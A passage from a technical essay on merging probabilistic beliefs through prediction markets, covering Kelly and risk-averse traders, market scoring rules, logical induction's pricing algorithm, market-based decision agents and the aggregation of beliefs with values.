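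They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. Trader *i*'s final share of the money is its initial share, $w_i$, times the probability it gave to the whole sequence, divided by the probability the market gave. Since no trader can end up with more than all the money, the market must have given the sequence at least $w_i$ times the probability that trader *i* did. With two equally rich traders, the market's probability for the sequence is at least half that of the better one. Over 100 rounds, halving that probability is equivalent to lowering the probability the better trader gave to each actual outcome by 0.7%. However, the guarantee compares the market with its best single trader, and a fixed mixture of traders can sometimes do better than any of them.

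Many gamblers bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and her colleagues show that this is equivalent to a full Kelly bet with the belief $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$, which lies between the trader's own opinion and the price. The price is still a linear pool, but each weight is now proportional to $\lambda_i w_i$. Wealth moves between traders more slowly in such a market. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, wealth was still spread much more evenly after 150 rounds than it would have been under full Kelly betting, and the price behaved like a frequency that discounts older outcomes by about 4% per round. This could help a composite whose environment changes. Fractional betting also softens the penalty for absolute certainty, since at λ = 0.2 a trader that gives zero probability to an event that then happens loses only 20% of its wealth instead of all of it.

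### Constant absolute risk aversion

Pennock and Wellman derive closed formulas for traders with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. Their utility from an amount of money *y* is $-e^{-y/\tau}$, where τ is the trader's risk tolerance in dollars. The best number of tickets to buy is

$$x = \tau \left[ \log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \right],$$

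where a negative number means selling. The trader's bet is thus proportional to the gap between its log odds and the market's. Purchases and sales cancel when

$$\log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}{\sum_i \tau_i}.$$

The price is therefore a logarithmic pool weighted by risk tolerance. With equal tolerances, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 give a price of about 0.62. If the trader who believes 0.8 tolerates three times as much risk as the other, the price rises to 0.72.

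Pennock and Wellman present this as an answer to the complaint that nobody can say what "expert weights" mean. In their market, a trader's weight can be measured from how the trader bets. But that doesn't make it the right weight, because a reckless component has a lot of influence whether or not it knows anything. Losing doesn't reduce that influence, because the formula for *x* doesn't contain the trader's wealth. A component that has lost every bet so far bets as much as ever on the next one. The model sets no limit on debt, and if a composite imposed one, the price would jump when a component was forced out.

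Pennock and Wellman also show that when the group trades one kind of ticket with outsiders, it acts like a single trader whose belief is the equilibrium price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances. The group is therefore less averse to risk than any single member. Suppose the two components each have a tolerance of $50, and someone offers tickets at 50 cents. The optimist wants to buy about 69 and the pessimist wants to sell about 20, so together they buy 49. A single trader with a belief of 0.62 and a tolerance of $100 would buy the same number.

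With several tickets, the price also depends on the partition, as the logarithmic pool does. The two components from earlier give A, B and C probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If they can trade only a ticket on C, they agree on its value and the price is 0.10. Once they can also trade tickets on A and B, Pennock and Wellman's formula for two mutually exclusive events gives C a price of 0.15. The price rises because the components now bet against each other on A and B. Each stands to win money in the case it thinks most likely, so it values an extra dollar less in that case, and tickets on C become relatively more attractive to both. The price therefore reflects how much the components value extra money in each case, as well as what they believe. Among Kelly bettors these effects cancel, and C stays at 0.10.

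### Isoelastic traders

Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study a family of traders that connects these two cases. An isoelastic trader stakes the same fraction of its wealth however rich it is, and a parameter η measures its aversion to risk. Kelly bettors have η = 1. If every trader has the same η, the price of each outcome *k* is

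$$\pi(k) = \left[ \sum_i V_i\, P_i(k)^{1/\eta} \right]^{\eta},$$

where each $V_i$ depends on trader *i*'s wealth and on how far it agrees with the others. The exponent 1/η shrinks the differences between the traders' probabilities before they are averaged, and the exponent η stretches the result back. As η grows, the price approaches a logarithmic pool with wealth as the weights.

Each of these traders bets like a Kelly bettor with a different belief, which Storkey and colleagues call its effective belief. The odds for this belief are the trader's own odds raised to the power 1/η, multiplied by the market's odds raised to the power 1 − 1/η. At η = 2, for example, the effective belief is the equally weighted logarithmic pool of the trader's opinion and the price. Wealth then changes by Bayes' rule applied to the effective beliefs, and it moves more slowly because these are closer together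 than the real ones.

The table shows what happens when two components with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 start with equal weight.

| Attitude to risk | Price | Optimist's next weight if the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Kelly bettors (η = 1) | 0.600 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Isoelastic, η = 2 | 0.610 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Isoelastic, η = 10 | 0.618 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
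| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.620 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The markets from Kelly bettors downwards have nearly the same prices, but their weights behave very differently. A composite that expects to keep the same components for a long time should probably choose among these markets by how fast it wants to shift trust between its components.

Storkey and his co-authors tested the idea on seven standard classification datasets. They took the 20 decision trees of a random forest, a classifier that normally averages its trees' answers, and made each tree an isoelastic trader with a randomly chosen η above 1. On all seven datasets, the market gave the correct answers higher probability than the ordinary forest did. Isoelastic traders also beat Kelly bettors. A market of neural networks did better still on three of the datasets. On the largest dataset, changing the traders' attitude to risk helped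 more than redistributing their wealth. These results date from 2012, when random forests were among the best general-purpose classifiers, so they are weak evidence about what works best today. They suggest that moving somewhat away from plain averaging helps when components have learned from much of the same data.

The experiments also settled bets in an unusual way, with each trader dividing its wealth equally among all the training examples and betting on them simultaneously before the market paid out. This changes what the wealth converges to. In the earlier example, two components always give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, and the record shows 50 heads in 100 flips. If they are Kelly bettors who bet on one flip at a time, the price ends up near 0.40, as it does with learning weights. If they bet on all 100 flips at once and repeat the exercise many times, the first trader's share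 settles at 2/3, which gives a price of exactly 0.50, the forecast of the best mixture instead of the best component. Traders in an ordinary market can't bet repeatedly on outcomes they have already seen, but the components of a composite can, because their money is only bookkeeping.

### A memory made of bets

A market can protect a composite from the Acme stockbroker, but only if the components bet on the right things. If the two Acme blocs are equally rich Kelly bettors who agree that the one-winner ticket has a 5/9 chance of paying, they don't bet against each other on it, and its price is 5/9. If they also have no bets on whether the anvil factory will fail, their wealth is still equal after it does. A ticket on the balloons failing then has a price of 1/2, and a composite that trusts these prices buys both of the stockbroker's tickets and loses.

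If the blocs had also bet on the anvil factory, its failure would have changed their wealth just as it changes learning weights, and the composite would refuse the hedge. So a component's wealth reflects only how well it has predicted the events it bet on.

With a ticket for every combination of outcomes, the protection doesn't depend on the traders' attitude to risk. Let $x_i(s)$ be trader *i*'s final wealth if *s* is true, and let $u_i'$ be the value it puts on an extra dollar. At the equilibrium price, every trader has arranged its bets so that

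$$P_i(s)\, u_i'(x_i(s)) \propto \pi(s).$$

If everyone learns that some outcomes are false, conditioning multiplies each trader's probabilities for the remaining outcomes by a constant. The relation still holds for the old holdings if the prices of those outcomes keep their ratios, so nobody wants to trade again, and the new prices are the old ones conditioned on the news. But the number of tickets doubles with each extra factory.

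Markets also work when components have opinions on only some questions. A component that doesn't know about balloons needn't trade that ticket, and the price will average the beliefs of those that do. This gives components different weights on different questions without making the prices incoherent, as long as some trader notices and exploits any inconsistency. If tickets on three exclusive possibilities cost 90 cents in total, any trader who notices that one of them must pay will buy as many sets as it can. Pennock and Wellman point out that such prices can't be an equilibrium, since demand would be unlimited.

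### Trading with a market maker

In the markets described so far, every buyer needs a seller. Many real prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone and moves its price after each trade. Robin Hanson's market scoring rules are the best-known design. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* receives $b \log (q/p)$ if the event happens and $b \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$ if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The larger *b* is, the more a trader must risk to move the price by a given amount, and the more the market maker can lose.

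A trader who cares only about expected money does best by moving the price to its own probability, so the price then reflects only that trader's belief. Chakraborty and Das, in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, show that a risk-averse trader instead stops between the current price and its own belief, so the price retains some influence from everyone who has traded. They prove that the resulting price lies within the range of the traders' beliefs and the starting price, and that it rises if any of these rises.

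When a trader with constant absolute risk aversion trades under the logarithmic rule, the new price is a logarithmic pool of the trader's belief, with weight τ/(τ + *b*), and the old price. If τ equals *b* and the price starts at 0.5, a trader with a belief of 0.8 moves it to 0.67, and one with a belief of 0.4 then moves it to 0.54. If they trade in the opposite order, the price ends at 0.64. The last trader gets a weight of 1/2, while the earlier trader and the starting price get 1/4 each. Chakraborty and Das find it reasonable to favour later traders if information improves over time, but the extra weight is just a distortion if a composite consults its components in an arbitrary order.

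The distortion disappears if these traders keep returning until neither wants to trade. The market maker then behaves exactly like another trader with constant absolute risk aversion, whose belief is the starting price and whose risk tolerance is *b*. In the example, all three have equal weight, so the final price is 0.58 whichever trader goes first. Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, similarly note that adding a logarithmic market maker to a market that matches a logarithmic pool biases the price towards the market maker's initial distribution. A designer should treat the starting price as one more opinion in the pool and choose *b* to set its weight.

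The linear pool is harder to reproduce. Chakraborty and Das find that a single trade with the logarithmic market maker averages probabilities only if the trader has a peculiar utility function that depends on the market maker's liquidity parameter, *b*. Kelly bettors approximately average them too when their budgets are small compared with *b*.

Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, let traders with limited budgets return as often as they like. They prove that the price converges, but the limit depends on the market maker's settings and on who trades first, as well as on beliefs and budgets. The order matters because early trades determine how much money and how many tickets each trader has later. In one example, two isoelastic traders with η = 2 have equal budgets and beliefs of 0.2 and 0.9, and the price starts at 0.6. It converges to 0.59 if the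 pessimist trades first and 0.58 if the optimist does.

The difference is small, and Sethi and Vaughan find that a simple formula comes close to the limit in most cases. It averages the traders' beliefs and the starting price, weighting each belief by the trader's budget and the starting price by the most the market maker could lose. In 100 simulated markets of five Kelly bettors, the formula was off by less than one percentage point on average. The formula gives 0.57 for the two-trader example, where the traders are more cautious than Kelly bettors. The limit tends to be more extreme than the average when most traders are near certainty. This extra confidence could be useful if the traders are overcautious, but otherwise there is no evidence to support it.

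All of these markets average beliefs in some way because their traders ignore what they could learn from the price. Traders who start from a shared prior and learn from each other's trades can produce a very different price. In the earlier example, two components start at 0.2, and each privately sees independent evidence that raises its probability to 0.5. In a market of Kelly bettors who ignore each other's information, the price is 0.5. Suppose instead that the two care only about expected money and trade in turn with a market maker whose price starts at 0.2. The first moves the price to 0.5. The second infers the strength of the first one's evidence from that move, combines it with its own, and moves the price to 0.8, which matches the prior-corrected product. Sethi and Vaughan cite a result by Michael Ostrovsky that prices converge to the fully informed belief if traders share a prior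 and are risk-neutral. However, each component then needs a model of the others, which a simple pooling rule was meant to avoid.

### Kelly betting as fairness

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of online posts, offers a different reason for Kelly betting. The title refers to a group of methods that tend to maximize the probability-weighted geometric average of something a reasoner values. Kelly betting is one of them because maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is the same as maximizing the geometric average of wealth.

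Suppose someone has $100 and believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and a stranger offers bets at even odds on either side. Betting everything on heads maximizes expected money, but leaves nothing if the coin lands tails. Garrabrant suggests treating the two possible futures as two selves who own the money in proportion to their probabilities. The self who will see heads bets its $60 on heads, and the other bets its $40 on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. Garrabrant describes this policy as respecting one's "epistemic subagents".

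Another advantage of the policy is that grouping a composite's components together or splitting them up doesn't change the net bet, as long as the money stays with the same beliefs. Suppose a friend who also has $100 gives tails a probability of 0.9, and so bets $80 on tails. The first bettor has $20 on heads, so the pair's net bet is $60 on tails. Someone with $200 who thinks the two are equally likely to be right gives tails 0.65, and also bets $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, the pair has $120 and $20, and the third person has $140. The third person now trusts the first bettor six times as much as the friend, so the next bets match again. If everyone instead bet everything on the likelier side, the pair's bets would cancel, while the third person would put $200 on tails.

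It may seem odd that betting to maximize a geometric average leads to beliefs that are an arithmetic one. The two averages are over different things. The geometric average is over possible outcomes, and what it averages is wealth. The arithmetic average is over components, and what it averages is probability. The connection becomes clearer if we ask which merged belief *Q* would get the highest average score when each component judges it by its own probabilities, using the logarithm of the probability *Q* gives to the truth. That means maximizing

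$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s P_i(s) \log Q(s),$$

and the answer is the linear pool. To get the logarithmic pool, one has to let *Q* supply the probabilities and maximize

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s Q(s) \log \frac{P_i(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting therefore supports linear pools with learning weights, and is not in itself a reason to multiply beliefs. Like those pools, it suits selves that represent rival hypotheses, since only one of those selves will turn out to exist, but it doesn't show how to combine components that each hold part of the evidence.

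The appeal to fairness is also weaker than it looks, because the simple division of money works only if the bettor can take either side of a bet at the same odds. Suppose each winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the two selves bet separately, they end up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. They can do better by cancelling their opposing bets, but then they have to divide the savings. Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining, which takes each party's gain over what it would have without an agreement, raises it to the power of that party's weight, and maximizes the product. He assumes that without an agreement they would have nothing. The result is the Kelly bet of about $17.90, which gives $117 after heads and $82.10 after tails, so the tails self gets the entire benefit of cooperating.

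If the selves could instead fall back on betting separately, the same bargaining method would give a bet of about $20.40, which isn't the Kelly bet. So fairness leads to Kelly betting only for a particular fallback. It is also unclear why a possible outcome of a coin toss should deserve fair treatment. The argument that the boundaries between agents shouldn't matter seems stronger, since it doesn't require hypotheses to have interests.

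## How logical induction sets its prices

The markets described so far assume that traders know how the tickets are related, for example that exactly one of three will pay. Pooling rules assume the same about components. A reasoner with limited computing time can't always work out these relations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that doesn't need the assumption. It produces probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and its traders don't need probabilities of their own.

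### Uncertainty about mathematics

Someone unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculation alone, whereas someone unsure how a coin landed has to look at it. Standard probability theory doesn't allow the first kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

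The usual Dutch book argument has the same unrealistic requirement. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money without risk from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let a reasoner's prices sometimes allow a sure loss, as long as no efficient strategy can keep winning forever while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

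"Logical Induction" describes a market with a ticket for every sentence of a formal language, worth $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each sentence and has to trade at those prices. Meanwhile a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

Some sentences can never be proved or refuted, so traders can't wait for tickets on them to pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market paying out only on proofs would give the probability that a sentence is provable, not that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's tickets in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to each sentence that is consistent with the theorems published so far and with the logical rules for words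 like "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither sentence can be proved on its own.

A trader exploits the prices if its possible net losses across plausible worlds are limited but its possible net gains are not. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one ticket a day and gain 50 cents a day once the proof appeared. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

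### Traders that know one thing

A trader in this market is a program that writes a list of orders each day. The number of tickets it orders can depend on the current and past prices of any sentence, but must vary continuously with them. The table describes some of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs and examples, along with one for digits of π.

| What the trader does | What it needn't know | What the prices have to learn |
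|---|---|---|
| Buys the cheaper of a sentence and its double negation, and sells the other | Whether the sentence is true | Both should cost the same |
| Buys a ticket on each of several claims when the set costs less than $1, if exactly one must be true | Which one is true | The prices should sum to $1 |
| Buys "this digit of π is a 7" below 10 cents and sells it above | How to calculate the digit | The price should be near 10 cents until someone can calculate it |
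| Buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high | What the sentence means | The price should settle down |

This is the main difference from opinion pooling, which starts from probabilities. The first trader in the table assigns no probability to the sentence, so a linear or logarithmic pool would have nothing from it to merge. A trader can specialize in one pattern and ignore every other question, but a pooling rule would first need probabilities for those questions.

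A trader can also have ordinary beliefs, and trading on them can produce the familiar pools. The following example isn't from *Logical Induction*. Suppose trader *i* gives a sentence probability $p_i$ and, at price π, orders $k_i(p_i - \pi)$ tickets, where a negative order is a sale. The price at which purchases and sales cancel is then a linear pool with weights proportional to $k_i$. If each trader instead orders $k_i$ times the gap between its log odds and the market's, as the earlier traders with constant absolute risk aversion did, the price is a logarithmic pool with the same weights.

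The market allows both kinds of trader, although the second kind has to cap its orders near prices of 0 and 1, where the log odds become infinite, and approximate the logarithm using simple arithmetic. The two kinds can also trade with each other. Suppose two traders have equal $k_i$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. If the first orders by the gap in probability and the second by the gap in log odds, the price is about 0.48, which is lower than either pooling rule would give. The price is closer to the second trader's probability because that trader's orders change at least four times as much when the price changes. The market has no fixed pooling rule, because its prices depend on how its traders respond to prices, and many of those traders have no beliefs to pool.

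### From strategies to prices

To defeat infinitely many traders at once, the algorithm combines them into one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. It then sets prices that leave the firm almost nothing to gain.

The first step is to limit each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10. In some plausible world, its past trades have lost $6 and today's order would lose another $8. It has only $4 left in that world, so the algorithm halves the whole order. The halved order uses up the budget there, so from the next day on the trader can't trade with that budget, even if a new theorem rules out that world. But the algorithm also runs a copy of the trader with every other whole-dollar budget, and the copies with large enough budgets can keep trading.

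Next, the algorithm lists all efficient traders. It can't test whether an arbitrary program is efficient, so it lists every pair of a program and a time limit that grows as a polynomial. If the program doesn't produce a valid order within its limit, it trades nothing that day. Only the first *n* traders on the list may trade on day *n*. The firm's order is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{\,b,k},$$

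where $B_n^{\,b,k}$ is the order of trader *k* on day *n* with a budget of *b* dollars. These weights shrink fast enough that the whole firm can never lose more than $2, even though it has infinitely many members. If one member could win without limit, the firm could too, because its share of that member's winnings would eventually outweigh anything the others could lose.

The last step is to find the prices. The firm's order depends on today's prices, and the algorithm has to choose those prices knowing how the firm will respond. Let $T(\pi)_\phi$ be the number of tickets on sentence φ that the firm orders when π is the full list of prices. Consider the adjustment

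$$\pi(\phi) \;\longrightarrow\; \max\bigl(0,\; \min\bigl(1,\; \pi(\phi) + T(\pi)_\phi\bigr)\bigr),$$

which raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy, lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

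The theorem doesn't show how to find such prices, and repeating the adjustment may not work. If the firm orders 2(0.6 − π) tickets on a single sentence, a starting price of 0.5 moves to 0.7, then back to 0.5, and keeps alternating, although 0.6 would clear the market. The algorithm therefore searches through lists of fractions until, on day *n*, it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the firm can't exploit the prices, and neither can any efficient trader.

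Continuity also prevents paradoxes. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. Its ticket is then worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price that clears the market. A continuous trader must order nothing at some price as it moves from buying to selling. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that efficient traders can't tell whether it will be below 50 cents.

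### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limiting prices form a single probability distribution over the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refuted sentences to 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting probability that one of them is true is the sum of their limiting prices, a condition that question-by-question logarithmic pooling doesn't meet.

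Logical inductors learn patterns long before the deductive process gets to them, which matters because coherence reached only after infinite time would be of little use. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. As *n* grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the output for input *n* being one of the three approaches 1, and so does the sum of its probabilities for the three separate outputs, even if the program would finish long after day *n*. Similarly, if exactly three of every seven sentences in a series are true, the sum of each group's prices approaches 3, even when it is hard to tell which three are true.

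The market also handles extreme opinions better than a logarithmic pool does, because a wrongly certain trader has no veto and can spend only its budget. If a sentence can't be refuted, its price can't approach zero. If it did, a trader with $1 could buy one ticket for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but there would always be a plausible world in which every ticket paid.

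The same caution keeps the inductor from becoming certain of some true generalizations. An inductor that learns from the theorems of ordinary arithmetic becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction exists up to any length it can efficiently describe. But its probability that no such proof of any length exists stays below 1, because the theorems of arithmetic can't settle the question if arithmetic is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and always become certain of a true generalization after seeing all its instances.

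The paper defines the probability of one sentence given another as the price of their conjunction divided by the price of the second, capped at 1. If an inductor conditions on a sentence consistent with its theory, these ratios satisfy the logical induction criterion for the enlarged theory. This property is weaker than commuting with updating, because if the deductive process later announces the sentence as a new axiom, the new prices need not equal the earlier ratios. Both sets of prices are unexploitable, but they can still disagree about sentences that the theory leaves open.

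The criterion is stricter than coherence in one way. A reasoner that knew the limiting prices and quoted them from the start would be exploitable, even though they form a proper probability distribution. A trader can take an endless series of sentences that the theory does not constrain and combine them one at a time, always adding whichever answer is less likely according to the prices. Each combination costs at most half as much as the last, so one ticket on each costs at most $1 in total. No theorem rules out the world where every ticket pays, so the trader's possible gain has no limit. A logical inductor avoids this because its prices rise in response to such purchases. It seems doubtful that the limiting prices are less rational for failing this test, since the gain occurs in a world to which they give almost no probability.

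### What can go wrong on a given day

None of these theorems guarantees that the prices are coherent on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, because bad prices on finitely many days never give a trader unlimited winnings. The algorithm also produces some incoherent prices on its own. It assigns a price of zero to every sentence that doesn't appear in the firm's order for the day, so a sentence and its negation can both have a price of zero.

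Conditional probabilities can be just as bad. If an inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, it might price their conjunction at 12 cents and one of the sentences at 1 cent. Without the cap, the probability of the other sentence given that one would be 1,200%.

The inductor can also lose on the bets that caused problems for other rules. It might sell tickets on A, B and C for 90 cents in total, or buy both of the Acme stockbroker's tickets. It only has to avoid making such mistakes so often that an efficient trader could win an unlimited amount at limited risk. This protection is weaker than that of a linear pool with learning weights, which can never suffer a sure loss. But the linear pool needs every component to start with coherent probabilities, which must already reflect the logical relationships that the inductor's traders are meant to discover.

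Strategies that take too long to count as efficient can still make unlimited profits. One example uses the earlier sentences, each of which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader with enough time to run the inductor's whole algorithm could calculate today's price in advance, so it would know whether today's sentence was true. It could then buy or sell at about 50 cents and gain about 50 cents per ticket. If it waited for each bet to be settled before making the next, it would never have much at risk.

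### Copies and shared evidence

The list of traders contains infinitely many copies of every strategy, because adding pointless instructions to a program or giving it a longer time limit makes another copy. Copies increase a strategy's influence, but they don't add confidence as the plain product does. In the illustration with linear orders, ten copies of the trader who believes 0.8 and one trader who believes 0.4 give a price of 0.76, which is still below 0.8. The firm's weights sum to one across the whole list, so adding copies can only take weight away from other strategies. If the copies are wrong, they lose money and eventually have to stop trading.

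The market rewards traders that combine evidence correctly, and has no formula of its own for shared or independent evidence. Suppose there are two quick but unreliable tests for a long series of mathematical claims, and the results follow the pattern in the earlier table of 1,000 cases. A claim that passes one test is true half the time, and a claim that passes both is true 80% of the time. Two traders that each use one test might together keep the price of a claim that passes both at 50 cents. But another trader on the list runs both tests and buys whenever a claim passes both. It gains about 30 cents per ticket on average, so the price can't stay at 50 cents.

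If efficient traders can't predict the claims better than these frequencies do, the theorems imply that prices approach the prior-corrected product's answers in that table, such as 0.80 for two positive results. The tests' independence doesn't have to be built into the market. If the second test had repeated the first, half of the claims that passed both would be true, and the price would approach 0.50.

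This works because anyone with enough computing time can run the tests. When the components of a composite have private observations, there may be no trader who can see both pieces of evidence, and then a trader can learn about the other's evidence only through prices. The market also needs many similar cases to learn from, whereas multiplying beliefs gives the right answer the first time if its assumptions are correct.

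### Turning prices back into a market

The algorithm shows that a market can produce unexploitable prices. There is also an argument for the converse, that a market of efficient traders could have produced any unexploitable prices, whatever their actual source.

Suppose a trader can't exploit a sequence of prices, and a second trader always does the opposite of the first. Whenever the first buys three tickets, the second sells three, so the market clears at the given prices. The second trader loses whatever the first gains. Since the first can't exploit the prices, its gains are limited, and the second can keep trading forever with a large enough finite budget. If the first could exploit the prices, the second would eventually run out of money and the construction would fail. The same argument works for all efficient traders together if their combined budget is finite, with one added trader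 taking the other side of all their orders.

This result describes logical inductors neatly but leaves their internal structure almost entirely open. It depends mostly on the added trader. If that trader takes the opposite side of every order at every price, the market clears at any prices, so the construction doesn't explain why the given ones occurred. Making the trader also buy below the given price and sell above it fixes this, but then the prices must already be built into the trader, and calculating them could be as hard as running the original reasoner. Many different sets of traders can produce the same prices, so an outside observer can't infer from unexploitable prices that a reasoner contains subagents, or what those subagents would be like.

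### Slow, late and dependent on a list

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical. Suppose the firm wants to trade only 20 sentences. With prices limited to whole cents, there would be about $10^{40}$ possible price lists, and the algorithm would have to check each one against about a million combinations of true and false. The actual algorithm needs more and more precision as the days go by.

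They reply that the criterion doesn't depend on this particular definition of efficiency. Allowing only faster traders would make the inductor faster but less capable. A designer could even use just a few hundred chosen traders, though the guarantee would then cover only the patterns those traders can detect. The prices might still be hard to find. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, note that calculating equilibrium prices for many goods at once is often intractable.

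Another objection is that convergence can be extremely slow. The theorems guarantee that prices will eventually be close to the right values, but give no useful limit on how long this takes. The firm's weights show roughly how much error the construction allows. Suppose the tenth trader on the list never falls as much as $5 behind. Its copies with budgets of $5 or more have a combined weight of $2^{-14}$, or about 1 in 16,000. The firm can't gain more than $1, and its other members can't lose more than $2 between them, so this trader can't win more than about $49,000. If it gains 10 cents each time three exclusive possibilities cost 90 cents, that mispricing could happen about 490,000 times.

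This is a limit on the damage, not a forecast. A trader that reinvested nearly all its money each round would turn $5 into $49,000 in fewer than a hundred rounds. If such a trader were also tenth on the list, the market would have to correct the mistake much sooner. But each round lasts until the deductive process settles the bet, which could take a very long time.

Moving the same trader from tenth to thirtieth on the list makes its weight about a million times smaller, so the most it could win rises from $49,000 to about $50 billion. Two designers who list the same programs in different orders will get different prices on most days. Their prices must still converge to the same answer for sentences that can be proved or refuted, but they can differ forever for sentences that the theory leaves open.

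Every Bayesian needs a prior, and the list of traders arguably plays a similar role here. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each sentence that can't be refuted has a minimum probability in the limit, which depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. Changing the programming language alters this minimum only by a constant factor. That is reassuring about the limit, but the factor could be as large as a million, and a reasoner with limited time has to act on early prices. A composite with a few well-understood components would usually do better to set their starting weights deliberately.

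### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor also sets prices for whatever sentences its traders mention, whether or not they matter to any decision. Caspar Oesterheld and others proposed the boundedly rational inductive agent, which applies a similar idea directly to choices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that it gives each decision to the highest-bidding trader. Roughly, such an agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

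This kind of auction discourages exaggeration. If a trader bids 8 for the right to make a decision and its choice earns only 5, it loses 3, and it can't bid more than it owns. As in logical induction, a trader can specialize, for example by bidding only on decisions about chess openings. The agent needs an estimate of how good the winning option is, but it doesn't need a probability for every sentence that might bear on the choice.

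Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend such auctions to tasks with many steps. In the simpler of their two designs, the trader that wins control pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. A trader that puts the system in a good position can therefore profit even if the reward comes later, because the next trader will pay more to take over. In equilibrium, traders should bid what the current situation is worth in future rewards. In the other design, each trader owns only part of the situation, so it never has to value all of it.

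They also prove that a market of this kind can do the same calculation as a simple neural network. The proof has the same weakness as the argument that turns prices back into a market. It gives money only to the traders whose settings match the network's layers, so it shows that a market can represent the network, but not that trading would ever find those settings.

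## Merging beliefs together with values

If the components differ in their values as well as their beliefs, the composite has to merge both before it can act. A utility function represents an agent's values by giving each outcome a number. The agent's expected utility from an option is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the agent's probability for that outcome given that option. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

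The Pareto condition requires the composite to prefer one option to another whenever every component does. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if all the components have the same beliefs, a composite that meets this condition and maximizes expected utility must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the components' utility functions. The condition is much harder to meet when beliefs differ. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a theorem showing that, under certain technical assumptions, a composite that maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference must copy one component's beliefs or one component's values. A stronger version of the Pareto condition can't be met at all.

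### Two gentlemen and a duel

Dietrich illustrates the conflict with a story adapted from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Two gentlemen have quarrelled and must decide whether to fight a duel. Gentleman 1 wins if he is stronger. Gentleman 2 wins if he is stronger, or if they are equally strong but he has a better weapon. Both value not fighting at 0 and winning at 1. Gentleman 1 values losing at −5 because he is afraid of dying, while Gentleman 2 values it at 0 because he isn't.

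| | 1 is stronger | 2 is stronger | 2 has a better weapon | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Linear pool, averaged values | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Logarithmic pool, averaged values | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |

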